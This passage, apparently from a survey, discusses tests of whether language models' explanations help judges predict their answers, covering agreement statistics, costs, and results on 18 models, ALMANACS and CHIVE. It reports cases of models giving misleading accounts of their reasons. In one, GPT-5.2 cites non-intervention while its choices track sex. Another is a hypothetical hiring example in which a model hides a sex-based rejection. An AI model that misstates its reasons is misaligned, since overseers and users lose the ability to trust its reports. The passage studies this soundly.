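Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the explained model's errors in the test, because a judge that always knows the right answer will then do badly. Their own tests did this, and judges could still score above 0.7 by sharing the classifier's mistakes. Balancing right and wrong answers therefore makes the shortcut easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. Hase and Potts go further and keep only questions on which the judge and the explained model disagree, but such questions may be scarce. They found them much harder to generate on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, than on their other datasets.

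Another recommendation is to use tasks that the judge can't easily solve from what it already knows. Mayne and colleagues' questions about whether an employee will leave or a customer will open a deposit are closer to this than film reviews are. But using harder tasks isn't enough, because a judge and an explained model with similar training may make similar guesses even when neither knows the answer.

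An empty explanation, such as the category name alone, is an easy control to run. If it scores as well as a real explanation, the real explanation's score is no evidence that it describes how the model decides. For written reasoning, researchers could add a similar control by giving the judge an explanation of a different question. If accuracy hardly falls, the judge is making little use of the explanation's content.

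Poché and colleagues also recommend using several judges and reporting their results separately. All five of Mayne and colleagues' judges predicted each of the 18 models better with its explanations, except that GPT-5 mini did not improve on Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model. The choice of judge therefore affects the size of the gain but not the conclusion that explanations help.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the judges agreed on which models explain themselves best. They used Kendall's W, which measures agreement between several rankings and equals 1 when all are identical. W was 0.75 for the five judges, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between pairs of judges. When they left out one judge at a time and compared the resulting pools of four, W rose to 0.95, but this is weaker evidence of agreement because any two of these pools share three judges. Most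 of the changes in rank were among models in the middle, whose scores were too close to separate.

A judge may also favor explanations by related models, whose style or assumptions it shares. The Gemma judge seemed to do so, but the two OpenAI judges did not, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the Gemini models relatively low scores. Averaging over five judges dilutes such preferences. When Mayne and colleagues compared models' own explanations with those written by other models, they also excluded every judge from the same family as either the explained model or the writer.

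Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if every judge in the pool predicts wrongly after seeing it. This is stricter than counting a single judge's errors, but the explanation is not always the reason all five judges are wrong. If the judges share an expectation about the answer and the explained model does something else, all five may be wrong whether or not they see the explanation. Comparing each judge's predictions with and without it would separate these cases.

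Averaging over judges can't correct an error that they all make. Three of the judges that Poché and colleagues used came from different companies, yet they agreed on about 85 percent of their predictions, and on the film reviews their predictions all followed the correct ratings instead of the classifier's. A larger pool of similar judges would have produced the same wrong result with a smaller margin of error.

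## Agreement between human and model judges, and the cost of each

Language-model judges can all make the same mistake, so researchers check them against people. Human and model judges may make the same predictions on the same questions, rank explanations in the same order, or benefit equally from reading explanations, and they can agree in one of these ways but not another.

A person and a model judge can be equally accurate but often make different predictions, or agree on most predictions but gain different amounts from explanations. If each predicts 70 of 100 yes/no answers correctly and they are never wrong on the same question, they agree on only 40 questions. If explanations raise the person's accuracy from 60 to 62 percent and the model judge's from 60 to 70 percent, the model judge gains five times as much, but with explanations the two could still make the same prediction on 92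 percent of the questions.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two judges who guess at random will agree on many yes/no questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In this invented example, a person and a model judge predict the answers to the same 100 questions:

| | Model judge: yes | Model judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: yes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Person: no | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

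The two judges agree on 70 of 100 questions. Each predicts "yes" 60 percent of the time, so if their predictions were unrelated, both would predict "yes" on about 36 questions and "no" on about 16. They would therefore agree on about 52 questions by chance.

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

Raw agreement can be high when kappa is low. If two judges each predict "yes" on 90 of 100 questions and agree on 80, chance agreement is 82 percent, so kappa is slightly negative. Kappas from two tasks are also hard to compare because one task may have a more lopsided mix of answers than the other.

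### Agreement on individual questions

Three studies compared human and model judges question by question. The first four rows of the table give kappas, averaged over pairs of judges, and the last two give raw agreement.

| Study and task | People with people | People with model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, StrategyQA | 0.504 | GPT-4: 0.486; GPT-3: 0.339 |
| Chen and colleagues, choosing the more helpful reply | 0.265 | GPT-4: 0.296; GPT-3: 0.058 |
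| Limpijankit and colleagues, news summaries | 0.54 | GPT-4 Turbo: 0.61 |
| Limpijankit and colleagues, medical suggestions | 0.74 | GPT-4 Turbo: 0.65 |
| Hong and Roth, without explanations | not reported | weaker judge: 60.1%; stronger judge: 56.6% |
| Hong and Roth, with explanations | not reported | weaker judge: 59.1%; stronger judge: 56.6% |

GPT-4 agreed with Chen and colleagues' annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. When choosing the more helpful reply, it agreed with the annotators slightly more than they agreed with one another, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that its judgments are less noisy than people's. They used GPT-4 as the judge for that task and kept human judges for StrategyQA.

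Matching a low level of human agreement is weak evidence that a judge is any good. To see why, suppose that every question has two possible answers, equally common, and that one of them really follows from the explanation. Each judge finds it with a fixed probability, and the judges' mistakes are independent. The kappas then determine how often each judge is right:

| | StrategyQA | Choosing the more helpful reply |
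|---|---|---|
| One person | 85% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 79% |
| Majority of three people | 94% | 85% |

These figures are only illustrative, since Chen and colleagues' judges could also abstain. But they show that GPT-4 could do better than a single annotator on the second task and still be wrong about a fifth of the time. They also show that a judge as good as one person can't replace the panel of three that Chen and colleagues used.

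Assuming independent mistakes also overrates the model judge if people and GPT-4 both tend to answer the question themselves and neglect the explanation, because this shared habit makes them agree more often without making either a better judge. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes lean in one direction. Mistakes that lean toward the explained model's usual answer raise the precision score, while random mistakes mostly lower it.

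The kappas for news summaries and medical suggestions are higher, but those judges had an easier job, because they checked whether a piece of information appeared in a text and did not have to predict anything. Agreement also varied widely between pairs of judges. On news, one pair of annotators had a kappa of only 0.35 and another had 0.71, so GPT-4 Turbo's lead over the human average depends largely on the one low pair. On medical suggestions, all three pairs of people had kappas between 0.73 and 0.76, but GPT-4 Turbo's kappa with one annotator was only 0.54. The human figures come from a small sample, because the three annotators shared only 3 of the 15 explanations of each kind.

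Hong and Roth compared actual predictions, and their results are the least encouraging. The overall agreement rate they give in their text, about 60 percent, is for the weaker model judge, and the stronger one agreed with people less often. If the people and the model had each predicted "yes" half the time, 60 percent agreement would be a kappa of only 0.20.

Agreement of 60 percent is roughly what we would expect if the people and the weaker judge made unrelated mistakes. Without explanations, people predicted 61 percent of the answers correctly. In the full experiment, the weaker judge was right about 84 percent of the time when it made a prediction. If it was equally accurate on the questions people saw, both would be right on about 52 percent of them and both wrong on about 6 percent, for an agreement of 58 percent. The same calculation for predictions with explanations gives 59 percent,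 which is what Hong and Roth found. The calculation is rough because they don't explain how they counted the judge's abstentions. But it suggests that people and the judge agreed mainly because each was often right, and that they found different questions hard.

The 60 percent agreement doesn't show that the model judges were worse than another person would have been. Two people who were each right 61 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on only 53 percent of the questions. Hong and Roth don't report how often their participants agreed with one another, so we can't compare the 60 percent with a human figure.

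Agreement also depended heavily on the kind of question. Explanations lowered the stronger judge's agreement with people from 66 to 48 percent on questions with added context, but raised it from 34 to 60 percent on presupposition flips, which add a condition meant to reverse the answer. Each of these figures covers about 50 questions and could easily be off by 14 points, but large changes in opposite directions clearly offset each other in the overall rate, which was 56.6 percent both with and without explanations.

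### Rankings of explanations

A researcher who only wants to know which of two kinds of explanation is better can use a judge that often disagrees with people, as long as its mistakes affect both kinds equally.

There is little direct evidence on whether human and model judges agree. In Limpijankit and colleagues' study, post-hoc explanations did better than chains of thought on medical suggestions, both with human annotators and with GPT-4 Turbo as judges. On news summaries, they did better with human annotators but worse with GPT-4 Turbo. The change of judge may not explain this reversal, because the articles and the explained models also differed. A proper comparison would have both kinds of judge evaluate the same explanations.

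*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used GPT-5 mini as the main judge and repeated the test for one explained model with DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought helped both judges most, raising the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points with GPT-5 mini and 17.9 with DeepSeek-R1. Among explanations based on measuring the influence of parts of the input, those that quoted the passage's most influential sentence worked best.

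The agreement was weaker when student models, trained to imitate the explained model with or without its explanations, replaced the prompted judge. The two methods agreed fairly well on which models' chains of thought helped most. For explanations that filled a template with influential words or sentences, the correlation was weak or negative. Each of these correlations covers only three explained models and two closely related measures of accuracy, so it could change a lot with a few more models. Still, a ranking from a prompted judge may not hold on another automatic test, and the paper does not show how closely it would match one based on people's predictions.

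### The size of the gain

In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised the model judges' accuracy by much more than people's, but only the model judges could abstain.

To make the comparison fairer, each of their abstentions counts as half a point in the table, which is what a coin toss would score on average. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| Follow-up questions | People | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
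|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | −2 | +14 | +10 |
| Written by GPT-4 | +1 | +16 | +7 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0 | +14 | +9 |
| Presupposition flip | +4 | +13 | +7 |
| Added context | +6 | +8 | +1 |
| Lexical substitution | +4 | +16 | +8 |
| Scalar adjustment | +2 | +14 | +10 |
| Average | +2 | +13 | +7 |

Even with this adjustment, the model judges' gains are several times as large as the human gain. People gained most on questions with added context, where both model judges gained least. The human figures are too uncertain for this reversal to mean much by itself, but nothing in the table suggests that the model judges' gains predict where explanations help people.

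The comparison has other weaknesses. People saw 50 selected items, but the model judges worked through the whole dataset. People also saw a mixture of chains of thought and post-hoc explanations, but the table uses only the model judges' results for chains of thought. The post-hoc results contain at least one impossible row, in which the weaker judge is correct on 35.8 percent of questions despite making predictions on only 33.2 percent. Some other rows are slightly inconsistent, so the adjusted gains are approximate.

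Mayne and colleagues' model judges, which could not abstain, gained between 5 and 12 points from the explanations. No people took the same test, so it is uncertain whether they would have gained as much.

### ALMANACS and its human check

In *ALMANACS*, an automatic benchmark for comparing methods of explaining language models, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) had people and a model judge make predictions from the same material.

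Its questions cover 12 topics related to safety, including hiring decisions, harmful requests and power seeking. Each topic has 15 templates with five blanks, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. In one template, a doctor in a remote clinic has to choose whether to treat a group of people or a single child. The blanks include the size of the group, the child's illness and the child's chance of survival. Each template produces 500 questions to learn from and 50 to be tested on. The test questions include phrases that never appear in the other 500, so a judge can't succeed just by finding a nearly identical example.

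The questions have no objectively correct answers, so an explanation can't help the judge just by teaching facts about the subject. Mills and colleagues also kept the templates whose answers a simple statistical model predicted least accurately.

For each test question, the judge, GPT-4, sees the ten most similar questions from the same template, each with the explained model's probability of answering "yes" and an explanation of that answer. The judge then estimates the probability of "yes" for the test question without seeing an explanation for it. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimate is from the real probability. A perfect estimate scores 0, and an estimate of 60 percent when the real probability is 80 percent scores about 0.09.

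Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation on two small models, flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl and vicuna-7b. The first was a similar question to which the model gave a clearly different answer, and the second was the model's written reasoning. The other two each listed the 25 most important words or word fragments. One measured importance by the model's attention, which is how much weight it gives each part of the text, and the other by integrated gradients, which estimate how much each part contributes to the answer.

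| Average score (lower is better) | flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl | vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Similar question, different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's written reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Important words, from attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Important words, from integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method consistently improved predictions, though some helped on single topics. Contrasting questions improved the score for predicting flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, from 0.19 to 0.15 (lower is better). But on questions about situational awareness, vicuna-7b's written reasoning made the score much worse, from 0.12 to 0.27.

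One possible reason is that GPT-4 could not use any explanations in this format. To test this, Mills and colleagues replaced the explained model with a simple weighted sum of phrase scores. Without explanations, GPT-4 scored 0.54. A vague description of which blanks mattered most, and in which direction, improved this to 0.30, and the exact weights improved it to 0.16. GPT-4 can therefore use an accurate explanation, at least for a rule this simple. With the real models, though, GPT-4 never refers to the explanations in the three published examples of its reasoning, and it seems to have worked out its estimates from the ten answers.

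For the human check, ten people spent 40 hours each making 1,848 predictions about flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl on five of the topics. They saw the same ten examples as GPT-4 and had to pass three easy qualifying questions. For both people and GPT-4, every explanation method's confidence interval overlapped the interval without explanations. Mills and colleagues count this agreement as evidence that the automatic benchmark is useful.

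It is fairly weak evidence, because two tests can both miss an effect if they are too small. People made only about 370 predictions in each of the five conditions. Comparing separate confidence intervals also misses smaller effects that a paired comparison could find, since people saw largely the same questions in each condition.

People and GPT-4 differed on hiring decisions, where the model's written reasoning and the lists of important words helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 0.02 on that topic without explanations, so it had almost no room to improve. It also predicted better than people on almost all the topics and kinds of explanation in the check. Mills and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is more likely to miss a helpful explanation than to credit a useless one.

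In Hong and Roth's results, by contrast, model judges gained much more than people did. A researcher therefore can't correct a model judge's gain by assuming that it always overstates or always understates people's gain. The direction of the error seems to depend on the task and on how well each judge does without help.

### Ratings of explanation quality

Another way to evaluate explanations is to ask judges to rate them. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied quantization, which makes a language model smaller and cheaper to run by storing its internal numbers less precisely. They asked 48 native English speakers to rate the trustworthiness and coherence of explanations from full-precision and quantized models on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated 15 explanations, and at least two people rated each explanation.

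People agreed with one another fairly well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71 for written explanations and 0.64 for edited inputs meant to change the model's answer. But people's ratings correlated only weakly or negatively with a language-model judge's, and never with statistical significance. People found the full models' explanations more trustworthy and coherent, and the judge's ratings did not fully reflect this difference.

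This is almost the reverse of Chen and colleagues' second task, where people agreed poorly with one another and GPT-4 matched them. Part of the reason may be that the explanations were so similar. Quantization lowered people's ratings by at most 8.5 percent, and small differences are hard for any judge to detect. The result also doesn't show that model judges fail at prediction, which is a different task. Researchers can check a judge's prediction against the explained model's real answer, even when the judge disagrees with people. Trustworthiness ratings have no such answer to check against, so there is little reason to use a model judge whose ratings don't match people's.

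### What the judgments cost

Chen and colleagues used ten follow-up questions for each StrategyQA explanation and three human annotators for each question, so each explanation required 30 judgments. At that rate, comparing two models with two kinds of explanation each takes 120 judgments for every original question.

Mayne and colleagues' experiment would be too large to run with human judges in most studies. With 18 explained models, 7,000 pairs of questions, five judges, and predictions with and without the explanation, the full design requires 1.26 million predictions. The judges made fewer because not all of them were given every pair, but the three with the widest coverage still made about 730,000.

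Mills and colleagues report paying a labeling company $320 for each labeler's 40-hour week, or $8 an hour, though the workers may have received less. Ten labelers cost $3,200, or about $1.73 per prediction. The predictions were slow, at 13 minutes each, probably because people had to read ten examples first. At the same rate, a simpler judgment that takes one minute would cost about 13 cents, and Chen and colleagues' 30 judgments would cost $4.

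The cost of a model judge depends on the length of the text and the price per token (a word or part of a word). Prices vary widely between models, but if a prompt with ten examples and the judge's reply total 3,000 tokens, and the price is $10 per million tokens, the total cost is $0.03.

| | Ten human labelers | Model judge, assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | $1.73 | $0.03 |
| 1,848 predictions | $3,200 | $55 |
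| 1.26 million predictions | $2.2 million | $38,000 |

The model judge is cheaper than the labelers at any price below about $580 per million tokens, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact price. The savings are smaller for one-minute judgments, but those usually also need less text.

Studies with people are often too small because human judgments are expensive. Suppose the true gain is two percentage points and explanations change a fifth of people's predictions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain, a researcher needs about 3,900 independent questions, each predicted with and without the explanation. At $1.73 per prediction, this costs about $13,500. Hong and Roth's human study had only 700 predictions in each condition.

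A model judge can easily make 7,800 predictions, but this only makes the estimate of that judge's own gain more precise. If explanations help the judge by 13 points and people by 2, a larger sample will make the researcher more certain of a figure that overstates the gain for people by 11 points.

### Combining many model judgments with a few human ones

A researcher can use a small human sample to correct a large set of model judgments. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the researcher has the model judge predict the answers to all the questions and has people do the same for a random selection of them. The human sample shows how far the model judge's accuracy is from people's, and the researcher adds this difference to the result for the full set:

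corrected accuracy = model judge's accuracy on all questions + (people's accuracy − model judge's accuracy, both on the human sample)

For example, suppose the model judge is right on 80 percent of 10,000 questions. On the 300 questions that people also answered, the model judge is right on 78 percent and people are right on 62 percent. People's estimated accuracy on the full set is then 80 + (62 − 78) = 64 percent. This correction removes the model judge's bias on average, even if the bias is large, provided the human sample is random and both judges follow the same rules about abstaining.

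Correcting for the model judge's bias can make the estimate less precise than one from the human sample alone. For each question, the correction uses the difference between the person's score and the model judge's score, where a correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one 0. On a yes/no question, this difference is 0 when the two make the same prediction and 1 or −1 when they don't. If they agree 60 percent of the time and are equally accurate, the variance of the difference is 0.40. If people are right 63 percent of the time, the variance of their scores alone is 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23. The simple correction would then need about 1.7 times as many human predictions to be as precise as an estimate that ignores the model judge.

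The remedy is to give the model judge less weight:

weighted estimate = people's accuracy on the human sample + w × (model judge's accuracy on all questions − its accuracy on the human sample)

With w = 1, this is the same as the simple correction, and with w = 0 it uses only the human predictions. The best weight is the covariance between the two judges' scores divided by the variance of the model judge's scores. The researcher can estimate this weight from the human sample. The table assumes that both judges are right 63 percent of the time and that the full set is very large. The last two columns give the number of human predictions needed for a margin of error of five points.

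| Agreement | Variance, simple correction | Best weight | Variance, weighted | Human predictions, simple | Human predictions, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model judge | 0.23 | – | 0.23 | 358 | 358 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 615 | 351 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 307 | 241 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 154 | 137 |

At 60 percent agreement, even the best weight saves only 7 of 358 human predictions. The saving is even smaller if the model judge is right 85 percent of the time, because human and model judges would then agree about 60 percent of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The simple correction starts to help when agreement passes about 77 percent. At 90 percent agreement, a researcher needs fewer than half as many human predictions.

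To estimate the simulatability gain, the researcher applies the same method to the change in each judge's score when the explanation is added, which is 1, 0 or −1. The precision of the estimate then depends on whether explanations correct and spoil the same predictions for people and for the model judge. High agreement within each condition doesn't guarantee this. If explanations changed a fifth of each judge's predictions, but on unrelated questions, the simple correction would roughly double the variance, from 0.20 to 0.40.

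A small pilot can show whether a model judge is worth including. With 100 questions, a researcher can distinguish 60 percent agreement from 80 percent. If people make each prediction both with and without the explanation, the same pilot gives a first idea of whether the explanation's effect on their predictions is related to its effect on the model judge's.

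## What the tests have found about models' explanations

### The first results

Chen and colleagues were the first to run a counterfactual test on explanations that language models write in their own words. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. The table shows simulation precision, judged by people on StrategyQA and by GPT-4 on the other task.

| Explained model | Explanation | StrategyQA | Choosing the more helpful reply |
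|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Chain of thought | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Post-hoc | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | Post-hoc | 83.9% | 91.5% |

People who drew a conclusion from a StrategyQA explanation were wrong 16 to 23 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues consider this poor, since guessing would be wrong half the time. The study had no baseline without explanations for comparison.

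Precision was higher for choosing replies, although the models were worse at that task (67 percent correct, compared with 76 percent on StrategyQA). Chen and colleagues conclude that an easier task does not guarantee more precise explanations. But the two columns are hard to compare because they have different judges, and in the second, GPT-4 was predicting its own answers or those of a closely related model.

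The 2024 version of the paper adds a comparison with people. Annotators wrote explanations for StrategyQA questions, GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions, and the same annotators answered them. Their explanations had a precision of 91.5 percent, compared with 82.8 percent for GPT-4's explanations of the same questions, so GPT-4's explanations misled the judge about twice as often. The result shows that higher precision is possible on these questions, though the comparison may favor people, who could remember their explanations when they answered the follow-ups.

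### Plausibility and human approval

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people can recognize a precise explanation by reading it. People rated four explanations of each answer, one of each kind from each model, for how factual and coherent they were. These plausibility ratings were almost uncorrelated with precision. The correlation across the four explanations, averaged over all the questions, was 0.012 or 0.021, depending on the type of correlation used.

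Noise in both measures may have made the correlation between plausibility and precision look weaker than it is. Two people's plausibility ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of only about 0.38. The precision of a single explanation is also noisy, because it usually depends on about six predictable follow-up questions. Chen and colleagues' 2023 preprint ruled out noise in either measure as the reason for the weak correlation, but the 2024 version makes this claim only for plausibility. Even if noise had reduced the correlation to a quarter of its true size, the true figure would be below 0.1.

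This matters because developers often train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A rater who sees one answer and its explanation can judge whether the explanation is factual and coherent, but not whether it fits the model's other answers.

In an example on Chen and colleagues' poster, a model rejects a 28-year-old woman who has applied for a programming job. It could explain that she has limited proficiency in Python and Java, or that she is a woman. Raters would presumably prefer the first explanation, even if her sex was the real reason. Training on their preferences would then teach the model to give acceptable reasons, and people who relied on those reasons would wrongly expect it to accept a woman with better programming skills.

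Chen and colleagues did not train any models, so their conclusion that RLHF may not improve precision is a prediction. Mayne and colleagues found some evidence that current training does help. They tested versions of the open model Olmo 3 saved at different stages of its training, and their results suggest that its explanations became more useful for prediction during post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training can include much besides human approval, so this doesn't show that approval was responsible.

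### Gains across 18 models

Mayne and colleagues' experiment is the broadest test of newer models, and it includes the baseline that Chen and colleagues lacked. The gain ranged from 3.8 points for Qwen3-0.6B to 10.8 points for Gemma 3 4B. The table gives the normalized gain (NSG), with each family's models ordered from smallest to largest. The margins of error are about two to three points.

| Family | NSG |
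|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B: 11.0%; 1.7B: 15.8%; 4B: 24.2%; 8B: 29.2%; 14B: 33.9%; 32B: 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 17.5%; 4B: 36.5%; 12B: 33.7%; 27B: 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 32.8%; mini: 34.3%; GPT-5.2: 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 26.8%; Sonnet: 33.8%; Opus: 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash: 30.8%; Pro: 28.4% |

The best explanations removed about a third of the judges' errors. The judges still mispredicted about 18 percent of the answers, and 30 percent for the smallest model. Inconsistent answers by the explained models account for only a small part of these errors.

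In the Qwen family, the NSG rises with each increase in model size. In other families, the trend stops early or never appears. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, has the highest score of all, and Claude Opus scores lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet by more than the margin of error. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, but that size makes little difference beyond a modest level of ability. They note that earlier studies using other measures of faithfulness found positive, mixed and negative effects of size.

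More reasoning didn't make explanations much more helpful either. Mayne and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at four levels of reasoning effort, from none to high. The NSG rose slightly for Claude and showed no trend for GPT-5.2. Among eight commercial models, explanations that followed longer reasoning were very slightly less helpful, perhaps because models reason longer about questions that are also harder for the judge.

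The subject of the questions affected NSG far more than the model's size or effort did. The average NSG was 42.8 percent for diabetes and 6.0 percent for the driving dilemmas. For six models, including all four Gemma models, explanations made the judges' predictions about the driving dilemmas worse. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of 33.7 percent overall but −30.4 percent on the dilemmas, so its explanations there increased the judges' errors by almost a third. A good average score therefore does not guarantee that a model's explanations are reliable for a particular kind of question.

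It isn't clear why the results on the dilemmas were so poor. Mayne and colleagues point to an earlier finding that models explain themselves less faithfully on ethical questions, but they also warn that their datasets differ in other ways, including difficulty and variety of features.

### Reasoning before the answer or after it

Chains of thought did not have the advantage over post-hoc explanations that Chen and colleagues expected. Averaged over the two models, post-hoc explanations were about one point more precise on StrategyQA, and chains of thought were about one point more precise on choosing replies. (The text of the paper has this the wrong way round.)

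Later studies haven't found a consistent advantage for chains of thought either. Hong and Roth found that post-hoc explanations helped both judges slightly more than chains of thought did, and concluded that a short, targeted justification is enough for a language-model judge. In Limpijankit and colleagues' larger run, chains of thought did better on news summaries and worse on medical suggestions.

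Mayne and colleagues compared the explanation shown to the user with the long reasoning the model writes before its reply. They could do this only for the Qwen models, whose complete reasoning was available. The explanations consistently had a higher NSG than the reasoning, although they averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722. This may be because the researchers asked the models to name the important features only in the explanation. The judges may also have had trouble finding the relevant parts of the longer text.

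Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the model gave its explanation before or after its answer, so this isn't quite a comparison of chains of thought with post-hoc explanations. In both cases, a model that reasons first can draw on its reasoning when it writes the explanation. The explanation may therefore be a good summary of the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning is uninformative.

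Chains of thought may not have shown the expected advantage because each one works through a single case, while the judge has to predict another. A reader who wants to predict a model's answer about the next patient may learn more from one sentence about which symptoms it treats as decisive than from several pages of reasoning about the first patient, even if that reasoning did lead to the first answer.

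Chains of thought do much better against explanations that researchers build from measurements of the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, chains of thought helped the judges more than verbalized feature attributions, which state in words which parts of the input most influenced the answer. In the Casablanca example, for instance, if an explanation states only that "BLT" and "Casablanca" were the most influential words, a reader doesn't learn that the model was thinking about pork, so they have little basis for predicting its answer about pepperoni pizza.

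### Explanations that mislead every judge

A positive average gain can hide explanations that do harm. For ten models, Mayne and colleagues report how often an explanation was highly misleading, with all five judges wrong after reading it:

| Model | Highly misleading |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8% |
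| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% |

With GPT-5.2's explanations, a judge was still wrong about 18 percent of the time on average. All five judges were wrong on 7.7 percent of questions, and these questions accounted for roughly two-fifths of the errors. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, all five would have been wrong on only about one question in 5,000.

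In one of these cases, the driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not taking active measures but swerved when the men and women changed places. A rule of sparing the women would fit both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

This looks like a model concealing a bias, so Mayne and colleagues checked whether misleading explanations were more common when sensitive features changed. For each feature, they divided the rate of highly misleading explanations when the feature differed between the two records by the rate when it didn't. A ratio above 1 means highly misleading explanations are more common when the feature differs.

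For income predictions, the ratio was close to 1 for race, sex and age, but higher for education (1.4 or 1.6; the paper gives both figures) and occupation (about 1.3). For predictions of breast cancer recurrence, radiation therapy had the highest ratio, 1.83. In the driving dilemmas, the ratio was about 1.1 when the groups differed in social status (for example, doctors and criminals). Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they used the features most relevant to the task, and were not trying to hide social bias.

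This is a reasonable description of the average, but weak evidence that models disclose bias when they have it. A ratio near 1 for race could also mean that race rarely affected the models' answers in these records. When a sensitive feature does affect an answer, the model's reasoning can omit it, as it usually omitted the patient's sex in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid cases.

### Unexpected behavior in real conversations

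Mayne and colleagues' questions have two possible answers and a short list of features that might matter. When a model does something odd in an ordinary conversation, almost anything in the prompt could be the cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, introduce an automated way to test explanations of such behavior. They call it CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

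1. The explained model responds 30 times to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behavior.
3. An investigating model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new responses to each version and measures how often the behavior still occurs.
4. An independent judge checks how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

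In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma evidently relied on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic.

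In another case, a model was asked for a lighthearted comedy but wrote a story of psychological decline. The phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused the shift. When the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the model wrote a comedy.

An investigation costs about one to two dollars, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigator. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits, not the resulting explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation, they take up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator had picked them as promising enough to test.

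Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them down into many labeled features. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without one of the tools. None of the tools improved the judge's predictions for either of the two explained models. The result was the same with judges from two other companies. Similarly, no explanation method consistently helped on the ALMANACS benchmark.

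The tools' reports usually mentioned both the feature the edit changed and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. The tool that describes activations in words made the connection explicit for only 0.6 percent of the claims whose edit had an effect. In the randomNum case, such a report might show that Gemma was representing both a maximum and a numerical range, but the judge would still have to guess whether one caused the other. A written explanation can state the cause directly.

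Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to explain their own unexpected behavior, using the investigators' explanations as examples. The trained models' explanations helped weak judges predict the effects of edits but misled strong judges, because they confidently predicted the effects of specific edits and were often wrong. A strong judge can work out a good deal from the conversation itself, so believing a wrong explanation reduces its accuracy more.

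Karvonen and colleagues had better results with a narrower kind of training, in which the same two models learned to answer yes or no to claims about their own behavior. Both models improved substantially, even on conversations from a different source. They also got better at recognizing when a hint in the prompt had changed their answer, although the training had not targeted hints. This is encouraging because earlier training methods had not carried over well. Hase and Potts, for example, raised their score by 35 points on prompts with hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

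CHIVE covers only surprising behaviors that an edit to the prompt can change cleanly. Karvonen and colleagues also filtered out unstable cases, such as a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. The results therefore can't show how well explanations work on average. They are more relevant to a user who has noticed something strange and wants to know why it happened.

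### Do models know themselves better than outsiders do?

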